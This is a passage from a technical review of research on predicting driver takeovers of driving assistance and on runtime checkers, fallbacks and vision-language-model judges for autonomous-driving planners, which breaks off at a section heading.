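*BATON* contains 204.9 hours of everyday driving by 173 volunteers. A device behind each windscreen filmed the road and the driver and logged the car's speed, pedals, steering, radar and location. Nearly all the takeovers happened during Level 2 driving, in which openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, steered and the car's own adaptive cruise control managed the speed.

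The tests use a fixed part of the collection, which contains 162.1 hours from 150 drivers and 1,793 takeovers. Software receives five seconds of data and predicts whether the driver will take over within the next three seconds.

Suppose a driver sees brake lights ahead and presses the brake, and the assistance switches off a moment later. In the detection test, the software receives the pedal and steering signals, so it can respond to the driver's action. In the anticipation test, the researchers withhold those signals and end the data at least one second before the driver acts. Only anticipation would help a driver who has not yet noticed the brake lights.

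The researchers tested each model on drivers it had not trained on. At one false alarm an hour, the best detector found 61 of 217 takeovers (28%). Allowing two raised the best result only to 32%. In the anticipation test, the best model found 2 of 92 takeovers at one false alarm an hour.

Of the detector's 61 hits, 52 came at least two seconds before the assistance switched off. The researchers measured this lead time from the switch-off rather than from the driver's first movement, so a driver may already have been pushing against the steering wheel when the alarm came.

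A second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the share of alarms that are real, averaged over all trigger levels. A random score would get a value equal to the proportion of takeovers in the data. For detection, the best model got 0.51, compared with 0.12 for a random score. For anticipation, the best model got 0.07, compared with 0.035. Giving the software up to a minute of earlier data didn't help, and neither did adding video from both cameras. The anticipation test is small, but a separate set of 160 takeovers gave similar results.

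The model was also much worse at detecting one kind of takeover than its overall figures suggest. It did well when drivers overrode only the steering assistance, with an area of 0.72, but its area was only 0.05 when steering and speed assistance switched off together. A warning would matter most in that second case, because the driver suddenly has the whole driving task.

*BATON* also tested vision-language models without training them on the task. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.20 for detection. Developers have since released far stronger models, so this result is weak evidence of how well current ones would do. The researchers think the missing input is information about the driver, such as eye movements or heart rate. Even that might not reveal a takeover that the driver decides on at the last moment.

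### openpilot's own predictor

The driving model inside openpilot already outputs the probability that the driver will disengage it, at five intervals into the future. The researchers recovered these predictions from the original logs and compared them with the takeovers that followed. Logs were available for only 26 routes, and only five of those, with 30 takeovers in total, were in the test set.

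On these routes, openpilot's predictor scored 0.29 for detection, compared with 0.12 for a random score. A model trained on *BATON*'s vehicle signals scored 0.77, but part of its advantage may come from recognising takeovers already under way, because it receives the pedal and steering signals. The same model scored only 0.48 on the full test set, so the results can change considerably with the choice of routes. For anticipation, the five routes had just three usable takeovers, too few to judge either predictor.

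The comparison therefore shows that a product's built-in prediction can miss much of the information in the car's signals. It doesn't show how well openpilot's predictor would perform across many drivers, or whether the predictor can warn them before they act.

### Before and after the switch-off

A larger collection, ADAS-TO, contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. Each recording lasts 20 seconds and is centred on the moment the assistance switches off. Yuhang Wang and Hao Zhou analysed it in November 2026 in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. The same university group built both collections with the same kind of device, but the two share no recordings.

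To study takeovers during continuous driving, Wang and Zhou excluded those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a traffic light, which left 6,206. In 65.6% of the takeovers where the driver braked or steered, the action began before the assistance switched off. The median gap was only 0.08 seconds, partly because pressing the brake usually switches off the speed assistance. A trigger that waits for the driver to act therefore usually gains very little time.

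The danger often grew after the driver took over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

The geometry of braking explains much of this. If $s$ is the gap, $c$ the closing speed and $b$ the rate at which braking reduces the closing speed, the time to collision changes at the rate

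$$\frac{d\,\text{TTC}}{dt} = -1 + \frac{s\,b}{c^2}.$$

The time to collision starts to rise only when $b$, the rate at which the driver reduces the closing speed, exceeds $c^2/s$, where $c$ is the closing speed and $s$ is the gap. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 6 metres per second has a time to collision of 5 seconds, and the driver must reduce the closing speed by more than 1.2 metres per second squared to increase that time. If a second passes before the brakes take effect, the gap shrinks to 24 metres, the time to collision falls to 4 seconds, and the required rate rises to 1.5 metres per second squared.

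These figures show that a driver's first touch of the brake does not end the danger. A system that hands over while a gap is closing has to leave time for braking to take effect, as well as the reaction time that takeover experiments measure. The figures don't establish that taking over made matters worse. Drivers tend to step in while a gap is shrinking, so it will often be smallest after they do, and nobody knows what the assistance would have done if the driver had left it on.

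Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 of the more dangerous takeovers. In 323 of them the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead, and in 97 of those the recorded data on that vehicle did not match the video. The data might show the vehicle late, in the wrong place or not at all. A score based on the same data could have stayed low while the driver could see the danger.

### An alarm based on the closing gap

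The same study tested whether an approach that a human driver would have handled differently could signal a coming takeover. The researchers fitted a model of human braking to 822 recordings of drivers following a vehicle after a takeover. For each moment of assisted driving, they then simulated what this average driver would have done over the previous second. They compared the two results using looming, which is the closing speed divided by the gap, or the inverse of the time to collision:

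$$D = \max\left(0,\; \frac{c}{s} - \text{looming predicted for a human driver}\right).$$

A car closing at 6 metres per second on a vehicle 30 metres ahead has a looming of 0.20 per second. If the simulated driver would have braked enough to reduce looming to 0.19, the excess $D$ is 0.01. An excess of that size raised the odds of a takeover within the next quarter-second by about 20%, after allowing for speed, current looming and other factors.

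As an ingredient of an alarm, the excess added little. Without it, a model using current looming, closing speed and similar measures had an AUROC of 0.756, and with it 0.765. The full model gave these results:

| Target false-alarm rate | False alarms in approaches without a takeover | Takeovers found | Found at least one second early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29 of 1,268 (2.3%) | 102 of 308 (33.1%) | 61 (19.8%) |
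| 5% | 67 of 1,268 (5.3%) | 148 of 308 (48.0%) | 90 (29.2%) |
| 10% | 147 of 1,268 (11.6%) | 178 of 308 (57.8%) | 118 (38.3%) |

This alarm looks much better than *BATON*'s anticipation models, but it had an easier task. It covers only approaches to a vehicle ahead, where the closing gap is a clue. The model doesn't receive the pedal signals, but the driver could start braking during the approach, and the car's motion would reveal it. The researchers also measured how early each alarm came relative to the switch-off, so some of the 61 early alarms may have come after the driver had begun to act.

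### False alarms per window and per hour

The 2% in the table is a share of selected stretches of driving, or windows. Each starts when the car begins to close on a vehicle and lasts up to three seconds. To get the number of false alarms per hour, engineers need to know how often such windows occur:

$$\text{false alarms per hour} = \text{false-alarm rate per window} \times \text{windows per hour}.$$

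At the measured rate of 2.3%, a car that closes on another vehicle 20 times an hour would have about one false alarm every two hours, and one that does so 200 times an hour in dense traffic would have between four and five an hour. Wang and Zhou can't say how often a car closes on another vehicle, because their recordings are short clips around takeovers and selected comparison periods from the same drives.

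*BATON* counts false alarms over whole drives, in three-second blocks. An hour contains 1,200 blocks, so one false alarm an hour is a rate of about 0.08% per block. That is nearly 30 times stricter than 2.3%, although the two kinds of window are not equivalent. The detector's 28% and the closing-gap alarm's 33.1% therefore represent very different levels of performance, even though the numbers are close.

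These results also depend on how the researchers chose the windows. About one in five of the scored approaches ended in a takeover, and 102 of the 131 alarms were real. If only one approach in 100 ended in a takeover, the same alarm would raise about 226 false alarms for every 33 real ones, a base-rate problem common to all rare events. The comparison windows were also unusually calm, because they came from periods with no driver input and no takeover for a minute on either side. This left out moments when a driver almost took over. In 311 other approaches, the driver took over only after the three seconds had ended, so an alarm there counted as neither a hit nor a false alarm.

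### Why drivers take over

All these tests treat a takeover as the event to predict, but drivers take over for many reasons. In ADAS-TO, 60% of takeovers came shortly before a turn, a lane change or a stop at a light or sign. *Takeover Context Matters* (Yang, McKerral and colleagues, 2023) grouped 739 takeovers from two commercial Level 2 systems, Super Cruise and Autopilot, by how the car moved in the next ten seconds. In the largest group for each system, the car hardly changed speed or direction. These two groups made up 63% of the total, and about four in ten of the takeovers in them came within a minute of leaving the highway.

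*An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) uses drivers' own explanations of why they intervened, because movement alone can't reveal their reasons. Seventeen Porsche employees commuted for a week with a system that controlled speed but not steering, and recorded a spoken note after each intervention. They intervened 3,335 times, or once every 1.7 minutes. With each driver given equal weight, 53.7% of interventions came from personal preference, most often for a different speed on a straight road. Another 27.7% involved traffic that the system was not designed to handle, such as a red light or a junction where the driver had to give way. Wrong data from the map, the sign recognition or the sensors caused 12.3%.

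The exact shares won't carry over to other systems, because the drivers already knew the product and the count includes small changes to the set speed as well as use of the pedals. But the study shows that a prediction can fail without missing any danger. A risk score shouldn't predict that a driver wants to go slightly faster. A red light requires the driver to act if the assistance can't respond to it, but warning the driver about it is a different task from detecting a plan that has gone wrong.

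Drivers also sometimes fail to take over when they should. If a car follows too closely and an inattentive driver does nothing, an alarm counts as false, even though it may have been the most useful one of the trip. The tests therefore measure how well software predicts what drivers do, which can differ from what they should do. This difference matters most at Level 3, because a driver who is reading can't make the frequent early corrections that these recordings contain, so the trigger has to respond to the danger itself.

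Dangerous takeovers may be easier to foresee than ordinary ones. In *ADAS-TO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched 15,659 takeovers from an earlier version of the collection and found 285 with a time to collision below 3 seconds or a gap to the vehicle ahead of less than 0.8 seconds. A vision-language model then examined images from five, three and one seconds before the driver acted. In 59.3% of the 285 cases, it found a visible clue, such as brake lights or a red traffic light, at least three seconds ahead. Clues were more common for hazards from other traffic (63.7%) than for bad weather, glare or darkness (37.5%).

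This is evidence that some clues were present, but it doesn't show that software could have used them. The researchers gave the model the time to collision and similar measurements from cases they already knew to be dangerous, and asked it to look for early signs. They did not test how often it found the same signs in ordinary scenes. Brake lights and red traffic lights appear on almost every city drive, so a warning based on them could raise many false alarms. A fair test would run the model on complete drives and count its alarms per hour.

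### Learning from imperfect takeovers

Developers also use takeovers to train driving software, and the same ambiguity can cause the software to learn the wrong thing. *LaND* (2020), an early example, trained a robot's network to predict how likely each planned action was to end in a disengagement. Because disengagements are rare, the researchers made half of the training sequences in each batch end in one. This helps a network learn about disengagements, but its raw outputs will be higher than the real risk, so engineers would have to recalibrate the outputs before using them as probabilities.

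Trigger levels learned from takeovers have a similar problem. HG-DAgger, for example, sets the level on the assumption that the expert steps in because the situation looks unsafe. With the Porsche commuters, more than half of the interventions would have reflected a preference instead.

In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained a planner already used in production cars, addressing both late and unnecessary takeovers. They collected 11,162 takeovers in three Chinese cities, with 30 seconds of driving before and after each. If the planner copied these recordings, it would learn to wait as long as the driver had, or to avoid a manoeuvre that had been fine.

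The researchers therefore built alternatives to what had happened. If a driver swerved around a street cleaner two seconds too late, the software can move the swerve forward. It takes the recorded path from $\Delta$ seconds later and slides it back to the car's current position:

$$p_{\text{early}}(t) = p(t+\Delta) - p(\Delta).$$

Here $p(t)$ is the car's position $t$ seconds from now, relative to its current position. The software makes five versions that start the correction between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds earlier. Some leave the road, because a turn that was right at one place may be wrong 20 metres before it. The software therefore adds the planner's 32 candidate plans and three random variations of each.

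A separate network then scores all the candidates. For normal driving, it learns to give the highest score to the plan closest to what the car did. For the six seconds before a takeover, it learns to score the recorded path below the alternatives. The best candidate replaces the recorded path as a training example only within those six seconds, and only if it scores more than 0.1 higher. This margin works like a trigger level for correcting the data, and about a third of the examples in that period were replaced.

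Ren and colleagues tested the retrained planner in 587 simulated scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. A run succeeded if the planner produced valid output and the car hit no road user, obstacle or kerb.

| Training | Scenes completed successfully | Another vehicle cuts in | Left turn across oncoming traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 70.87% | 86.94% | 42.55% |
| Copying the recorded takeovers | 75.30% | 84.90% | 63.83% |
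| Selectively corrected takeovers | 81.60% | 92.65% | 72.34% |

Copying the takeovers helped overall, so even imperfect ones contain useful information. But it made the planner slightly worse when another vehicle cut in, where a late reaction is especially harmful. The corrected examples improved performance in both situations. Without the margin and the six-second limit, the software replaced 78% of the examples and success fell by about two percentage points, which suggests many of the recorded paths were worth keeping.

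Moving the corrections earlier seems to account for much of the gain. Success was 75.25% with one early version and 81.48% with the full method's five, on nearly the same scenes. With three versions it was 75.93%, so almost all of the improvement came from the last two. The paper doesn't report how much results vary when the same training is repeated, so these differences are hard to interpret.

The method still treats the run-up to every takeover as a sign that the recorded path was poor, whether the driver was frightened or only impatient. The margin limits the harm from this assumption but doesn't separate the two cases. The test also misses some of the problems drivers were correcting. Navigation problems, such as failing to get into the lane for a right turn, caused 35.8% of the takeovers, but a car that misses its turn without hitting anything passes the collision checks. The other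 vehicles in the simulation follow their recorded paths, so they can't brake or make room when the retrained planner acts earlier than the original one did.

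## Can software check plans reliably in place of a person?

A program that checks plans has to recognise a bad plan and have a better alternative, but it doesn't have to predict what a driver will do. Engineers can't trace how a large neural network arrives at a path, so the usual design leaves the planner unchanged and adds a separate checker. The planner proposes a path, and the checker accepts or rejects it. If the path is rejected, the vehicle switches to a fallback, which may be another path, another planner or the brakes.

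This helps only if several things go right in turn. Let $c$ be the share of the planner's bad plans that the checker rejects, $a$ the share of those rejections for which the fallback finds a safe alternative, and $t$ the share of those alternatives that arrive in time. Then

$$\text{share of bad plans put right} = c \times a \times t.$$

Values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 look respectable one by one, but together they put right only half of the bad plans.

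$c$ depends on whether the checker's errors differ from the planner's. Suppose 1 plan in 1,000 is bad, and the checker misses 5% of the faults that engineers insert at random. If its errors are independent of the planner's, a bad plan gets through once in 20,000 plans. But suppose half of the bad plans occur because a camera that both programs use failed to show a pedestrian. The checker misses all of those and 5% of the rest, so a bad plan gets through about once in 1,900 plans. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) simulates such double failures, in which perception and the driving policy, including its safety monitors, both mishandle the same hazard. Double failures added little risk in the simulation, but only because the chosen settings made perception failures rare.

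A planner can sometimes produce a good alternative to its default plan. The method in *Greedy Decoding Hides Good Plans* (2026) draws several plans from an unchanged planner and uses a small network to pick the best. That network learns only how plans for the same scene compare with each other, so it can't detect when all of them are bad.

### Different planners, same failures

Planners with different sensors and designs often fail in the same places. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests this in the CARLA simulator with 100 pairs of short routes. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA situation, and the other changes one thing about it, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal. The changes cover 17 kinds of scene. Seven learned planners had success rates 22.8% lower on average on the changed routes. A rule-based program with perfect information completed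 95% of the changed routes, so nearly all of them were possible to complete.

In one scene, a wall blocks the road, usually with a full-size photograph of a road printed on it. The four strongest planners fell from nearly perfect scores to zero. One of them, TransFuser++, has a lidar, which measures distance and so should not be affected by a photograph. In another scene, trucks, vans or hay bales block every lane. PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5% of its score there, although the simulator gave it the true position of every object. Its training data had few examples in which the right response was to stop and wait.

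Different sensors alone do not make a second planner independent, because it can have the same gaps as the first if both learned from the same kind of driving. A cruder check, such as a rule against driving into anything solid, may be more useful. In one case, the obstacle was plainly visible in TransFuser++'s lidar readings, but its detector did not mark any object there. Such a rule would not have needed to recognise what the object was. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation and do not argue that the scores carry over to real roads.

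### How AutoAgent0 works

AutoAgent0, from October 2026, adds a checker and a fallback to an existing planner without retraining it. In most of the tests, the planner is SparseDriveV2, which drives using six cameras.

The system starts by correcting the list of objects around the car. A separate detector, from the BridgeDrive driving system, adds lidar and radar data. The researchers trained two more modules for it, one for pedestrians and one for static obstacles. The software can also compare the detections with the raw lidar points. A detected object with no matching points may be false, and a cluster of points with no matching object may be something the detector missed. If the disagreement lasts, the software sends the camera image, with the spot marked, to a vision-language model, which returns "keep", "drop" or "uncertain". The car keeps driving in the meantime, and the software ignores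 results that are too old or not confident enough.

A rule-based verifier then scores the planner's candidate plans against the corrected scene, using the modified PDM score, and rejects any below 0.43. It predicts how other vehicles will move from their current motion, and assumes that a walking pedestrian will keep going in the same direction at at least 1.5 metres per second. With SparseDriveV2, it checks only the end of each plan against the map, so a plan that leaves the road and returns within four seconds could pass that check.

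If every candidate fails, recovery planning begins. The vision-language model receives images from the front camera, the route instruction, the reasons for the rejection and a list of ready-made manoeuvres. The full list has fifteen, including waiting, creeping forward, reversing, a three-point turn and passing an obstacle through the next lane. The model picks a kind of manoeuvre, and ordinary software generates paths for it by trying different distances and speeds, then submits them to the same verifier. If none passes, the model receives the reasons and has to choose a different kind of manoeuvre. If there is still no acceptable path after at most three calls to the model, the car brakes.

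*AutoAgent0* describes one run in which another vehicle blocks the lane. The model, Anthropic's Opus 5, first chose to pass on the right. When its attempts to move forward and sideways failed, it chose to reverse, which made room. It then passed on the right and finished the route without a collision.

### Fewer collisions, more stuck cars

The researchers added the parts one at a time on Fail2Drive's 200 routes. A route counts as a success only if the car finishes within 180 seconds of simulated time without a collision or another serious infraction.

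| Version | Successful routes per 100 | Collisions per 100 routes |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4 | 44.5 |
| With verification | 60.0 | 9.5 |
| With verification and scene correction | 74.0 | 5.0 |
| Full system, with recovery planning | 83.4 | 14.5 |
| Full system with perfect scene information | 90.3 | 11.0 |

Verification alone cut collisions by almost four-fifths, from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but slightly fewer routes succeeded. When the checker caught a bad plan, this version had no usable alternative and could only brake. Of every 100 routes, 40 failed. At most 9.5 of those can have involved a collision, so at least 30.5 failed for another reason, such as the car braking and never moving again.

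Scene correction improved both numbers, because finding a pedestrian the first detector missed prevents a collision, and removing a falsely detected obstacle lets the car continue.

Recovery planning then raised success by 9.4 routes in 100 and collisions by 9.5. The researchers say collisions rose because a car moving past a blockage has more chances to hit something than one that brakes behind it. The verifier may also contribute, because for a car starting from rest it checks for collisions no more than 3 seconds ahead, while a pass through the next lane takes about 6 seconds. Narrower checks cover the rest of the manoeuvre as new observations come in.

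Based on these two numbers alone, anyone who thinks a collision is worse than a stuck car should prefer the version that only brakes. But the benchmark's driving score, which deducts points for collisions and rewards distance covered, rose from 76.0 to 80.0 with recovery planning. Neither measure accounts for how severe the collisions were.

A further test separated the value of having more manoeuvres from the value of choosing well among them. When the software picked a manoeuvre at random, 73.0% of routes succeeded, with 21 collisions per 100 routes, which is worse on both counts than braking. When the vision-language model chose, success was 77.0% and collisions fell to 12.5 per 100 routes. Letting the model try up to three times without telling it what had gone wrong barely changed these results (77.3% and 12.5). The full system, which also tells the model why the verifier rejected its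 choice, raised success to 83.4% but also raised collisions to 14.5.

Giving the full system perfect scene information from the simulator removed about two-fifths of its remaining failures, which makes perception its largest single weakness. Even with this information, it still had 11 collisions per 100 routes, which must come from its predictions, its rules or the way the car carried out the plan.

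The system also improved results outside CARLA. On NavSafe-∞, a benchmark with 280 photorealistic scenarios, it raised SparseDriveV2's success rate from 48.8% to 63.6% without the two extra detection modules. The ride became rougher, and the comfort score fell from 93.4 to 76.0.

### Supervisors that made things worse

The researchers also compared AutoAgent0 with six other ways to supervise the same planner. One brakes when the car gets closer than the safe distance given by a formula known as RSS. Two use model predictive control to adjust the plan. Another is the uncertainty monitor described earlier, which slows the car when none of the planner's candidates clearly stands out. The last two are versions of AESOP, an earlier design from *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024). The car drove 160 routes once with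 each method.

| Supervisor | Successful routes out of 160 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 63.8% |
| Safe-distance rule | 89 | 55.6% |
| Predictive control of speed | 78 | 48.8% |
| Predictive control of speed and steering | 90 | 56.3% |
| Uncertainty monitor | 74 | 46.3% |
| AESOP, adapted | 78 | 48.8% |
| AESOP with AutoAgent0's manoeuvres | 98 | 61.3% |
| AutoAgent0 | 134 | 83.8% |

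All six alternatives did worse than no supervision. If a supervisor stops the car and can't get it moving again, a route that might have ended in a collision times out instead, and the supervisor also stops cars that would have been fine.

The uncertainty monitor had the lowest success rate, and two traced encounters show that it could also fail to act when needed. In one, the monitor never triggered as animals crossed the road, and the car had a collision. The monitor uses only the planner's ratings of its own candidates, so it doesn't trigger if the planner rates driving on clearly above the alternatives. In the other, the pedestrian-in-lane case from the discussion of trigger levels, a warning appeared but ended before the required three updates. AutoAgent0 avoided a collision in both encounters because its verifier compares the path with the objects on the road, even when the planner's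 ratings show no uncertainty.

The comparison was not entirely even, because a correction from any of the six rivals could replace the planner's plan only if it scored higher on AutoAgent0's version of the PDM score, which rewards progress. AutoAgent0's emergency braking doesn't have to outscore the plan it replaces. A plan to stay put can't outscore one that makes full progress towards another vehicle and fails only the time-to-collision check, so it would not replace that plan. In the animal encounter, the safe-distance rule's correction was to brake, but the planner's own plan scored higher, so the car kept going. The table may therefore understate how many collisions a plain braking rule can prevent, though more braking would probably also leave more cars stuck.

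### AESOP: keeping options open while a slow model answers

Because a language model may take seconds to respond, AESOP has a fast stage and a slow one. The fast stage turns a description of the current scene into a list of numbers and compares it with stored lists from ordinary operation. It raises an alarm if the scene is less familiar than 95% of the ordinary ones. A small language model computed the list in 0.028 seconds on a computer suitable for a drone.

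The alarm starts the slow stage, in which a larger language model decides whether to carry on or to head for one of several safe regions. Meanwhile the vehicle has to keep all of those regions within reach. AESOP plans a separate path to each one but requires the paths to share their first $K$ control inputs:

$$u^{i}_{t:t+K} = u^{j}_{t:t+K} \quad \text{for all safe regions } i, j,$$

where $K$ covers the longest time that the model may take. For those steps the vehicle does the same thing whatever the answer turns out to be. In practice it usually slows down.

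Sinha and colleagues simulated a delivery drone in 500 scenarios and allowed the language model 1.5 seconds to choose a region. The drone always reached the region the model chose. The success rate was 23% with a planner that kept a recovery path available but ignored the delay, and 15% with one that looked for a path only after the alarm. The test did not measure whether the model's choice was right. The 1.5 seconds allowed was also less than the models took on the real drone when they reasoned step by step, where GPT-3.5 averaged 3.1 seconds and GPT-4 averaged 18.9.

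The version adapted for Fail2Drive had a success rate 15 percentage points lower than the unsupervised planner's. According to *AutoAgent0*, the likely reason is that it intervened too often in these scenes, which kept the car from making progress. The language model could also choose only between driving on and stopping, and neither gets a car past a parked lorry. When the researchers gave it AutoAgent0's manoeuvres, success rose from 48.8% to 61.3%, though it used default settings for each manoeuvre and couldn't revise a rejected one.

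Using a smaller language model than AutoAgent0's may explain part of the remaining gap, but not much of it, since AutoAgent0 still reached 80.5% on the full benchmark with a small model. The result is weak evidence of how well AESOP works on a drone, which can often hover or land nearby.

The fast stage can raise many false alarms on unfamiliar streets, which would matter on the road. In CARLA scenes, a version that compared camera images directly caught 86% of anomalies with 5% false alarms. False alarms rose to 57% when its stored examples came only from routes that never passed the anomalies, because streets that merely looked new also counted as unusual.

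### The simulator waits for the answer

AutoAgent0's researchers tried three vision-language models for recovery planning and measured their response times on the same 20 saved situations.

| Model | Success rate | Collisions per 100 routes | Median response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.5% | 21.0 | 8.9 s |
| Opus 5 | 83.4% | 14.5 | 4.7 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.4% | 12.5 | 4.4 s |

All three had higher success rates than the version that only brakes. The smallest, Qwen, more often described things that weren't there and interpreted the same scene differently from one moment to the next. In the run with the blocked lane, it switched between creeping and swerving while misjudging which way the other vehicle was moving, and ended with both a collision and a timeout. GPT-6 Astra also misjudged the vehicle's motion, but it braked and waited, which left time to correct the mistake and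 pass safely.

The response times did no harm in the tests because the simulation freezes other cars and pedestrians until a recovery request is answered. On a real road, a car travelling at 10 metres per second would cover 44 metres during GPT-6 Astra's median response and 89 metres during Qwen's. In a sample of 12 routes, the system made 60 recovery requests to Opus 5, or five per route, and each took about four seconds.

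A car that has already stopped behind an obstacle can often wait that long, and many recoveries start from a stop. The researchers acknowledge that the tests don't show whether a moving car would be protected during the delay. They conclude that a real vehicle would need separate low-level safety control that keeps running while the model responds. AESOP's shared control inputs are one way to preserve the car's options during that time.

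Like the language model, the planner and the plan check are slow. The simulated car was supposed to update its plan 20 times a second, or once every 0.05 seconds. The planner alone took a median of 0.40 seconds on the shared computers used for the measurements, and checking a batch of its plans took another 0.08 seconds.

### Vision-language models as judges

AutoAgent0 uses fixed rules for the final decision on a path. A simpler design would show a vision-language model the road with the planned path drawn on it and ask whether the plan is safe. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this design on 15,321 moments from three kinds of Fail2Drive scene. They counted a plan as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds caused a collision.

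| Model and method | Unsafe plans flagged | Safe plans flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, its own answer | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, calibrated | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, its own answer | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, calibrated | 88.4% | 44.5% |

In their answers, the models approved most of the plans that led to a collision. The calibrated versions use a small classifier instead of the model's answer. It estimates the risk from the network's internal state just before the answer, and conformal calibration sets a trigger level intended to miss at most 10% of unsafe plans. The method gives more weight to past examples that resemble the current scene.

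The internal state evidently holds information that the answer doesn't convey. When Marques and colleagues calibrated the models' original scores instead, the monitor had to flag over 95% of safe plans to catch nearly all the unsafe ones. But the better method still flags about half of all safe plans. About 16% of the plans in this test were unsafe, so roughly a quarter of the calibrated Qwen monitor's alarms were for unsafe plans. If 1 plan in 10,000 were unsafe, as in the earlier example, about 1 alarm in 5,800 would be for an unsafe plan.

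Those two models are small. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested larger ones on a different question, whether two seconds of human driving were reasonable in the circumstances. People labelled 1,083 examples and judged 76.7% of them reasonable. GPT-5.4 agreed with the labels in 76.7% of cases at best, the same as if it had approved every example. Its AUROC was 48.6%, about the same as guessing, and Gemini 3.1 reached 56.6%. A purely rule-based score did little better at 57.7%, but it was at a disadvantage because the researchers had deliberately picked driving that the rules scored low.

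Sun and colleagues got the best result, 78.9%, by training an 8-billion-parameter model to decide which rules apply in a scene and using ordinary code to calculate whether the path obeys them. For example, when a car moves into the opposite lane to get around roadworks, the model can drop the lane-keeping rule but keep the collision check. In a comparison of smaller models, one trained to choose rules reached 78.0% and one trained to give a score directly reached 68.7%.

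This supports AutoAgent0's choice to leave geometry to code. But it did not test a live supervisor, because the model received correct positions for the surrounding objects and never affected how a car drove. GPT-5.4 is also older than the GPT-6 Astra model in AutoAgent0's tests, so its results may be a poor guide to what newer models can do.

A model with a good average score can also make systematic errors. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) reports such errors in openly available models with competitive benchmark scores. It emphasizes questions with a negation, such as whether a pedestrian is *not* present. It would be hard to rely on a supervisor whose verdict on a junction depended on whether it was asked if the junction was "safe" or "unsafe".

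### When planner and checker share an error

AutoAgent0's results allow a rough test of how much the checker's independence from the planner matters. On Fail2Drive, the checker always used BridgeDrive's detector, and BridgeDrive was one of the three planners it supervised.

| Planner | Success alone | Success with AutoAgent0 | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 32.0% | 69.0% | 54% |
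| SparseDriveV2 | 63.4% | 83.4% | 55% |
| BridgeDrive | 85.0% | 90.3% | 35% |

The system removed a smaller share of failures when the planner and checker shared a detector, as one would expect if both miss the same objects. This evidence is only suggestive, because BridgeDrive is the best of the three planners and its remaining failures may be harder. The checker also has extra pedestrian and obstacle modules, so it isn't an exact copy.

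Part of SparseDriveV2's improvement under supervision may come from better sensing, which a manufacturer could also give to the planner. SparseDriveV2 drives from cameras alone, and its supervisor adds lidar, radar and a better detector. BridgeDrive with no supervisor succeeded on 85.0% of routes, slightly more than SparseDriveV2 with one. On the changed routes, however, supervised SparseDriveV2 succeeded on 81.0% and unsupervised BridgeDrive on 75.0%, so the checking and recovery seem to add most in unfamiliar scenes.

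Some monitors read the planner's internal state, which ties them even more closely to the planner they check. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that measures of how unusual a scene was for the planner were nearly useless for predicting its errors. A monitor trained on the planner's internal state did much better on some kinds of error. On sharp curves, where the planner most often headed in the wrong direction, every monitor performed close to chance.

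A vision-language model can fail in the same situations as a planner even if the two share no software. Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, trained one to list facts about each scene, such as the colour of the light and the distance to the first required stop. Fixed rules then removed any path that contradicted that list. The model missed about a third of red lights in real images, and in one in five real scenes it reported a clear road when the car had to stop.

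On a benchmark of difficult scenes, the check raised the planner's score by 2.4 points from 41.2. The checked plans scored 2.0 points higher than those from a control that changed the same plans without using the facts, but that difference could have been chance. With exact facts from the map and the recorded data, they scored 3.6 points higher than a matching control, which is unlikely to be chance. So the rules could help if the facts were right. But Jain and colleagues found no extra benefit in rare kinds of scene, where a planner is most likely to need checking, and the model's facts were also less accurate there.

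Some designs check whether a driving model's plan matches its own description. The monitor in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) compares the manoeuvre a model describes with the path it then plans. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) penalises a model during training if its description includes a hazard straight ahead but its plan doesn't slow the vehicle down. Either check can expose a model that describes a pedestrian and plans to drive on, but neither helps if the model fails to detect the pedestrian, describes an empty road and plans a path straight through.

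## When should a car hand control back to the driver?

A Level 3 car can ask the driver to take over when its software can't handle what lies ahead. This makes sense only if the driver is likely to be ready before the system reaches its limit, and if manual driving would then be safer than the car's best option on its own, which may be to continue, slow down or stop.

Let $q$ be the chance that the driver has the car under control in time. Let $L_{\text{ready}}$ be the expected harm if so, $L_{\text{late}}$ the expected harm if not, and $L_{\text{alone}}$ the expected harm of the car's best action without the driver. A request is worthwhile when

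$$q\,L_{\text{ready}} + (1-q)\,L_{\text{late}} < L_{\text{alone}}, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{L_{\text{late}}-L_{\text{alone}}}{L_{\text{late}}-L_{\text{ready}}}.$$

Suppose the harm is 1 unit if a ready driver takes over, 10 if the car stops in its lane, and 100 if the car reaches its limit with nobody in control. A request to take over is then justified only if the probability $q$ that the driver is ready in time is at least 91%. If the car can still stop when nobody responds, and this later stop causes 12 units of harm, the threshold falls to 18%. A car that keeps its ability to stop can therefore request a takeover even when the driver may not be ready. If manual driving would be no safer than the car's own best action, as may be true in thick fog, no value of $q$ justifies the request.

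### Five seconds and thirteen seconds

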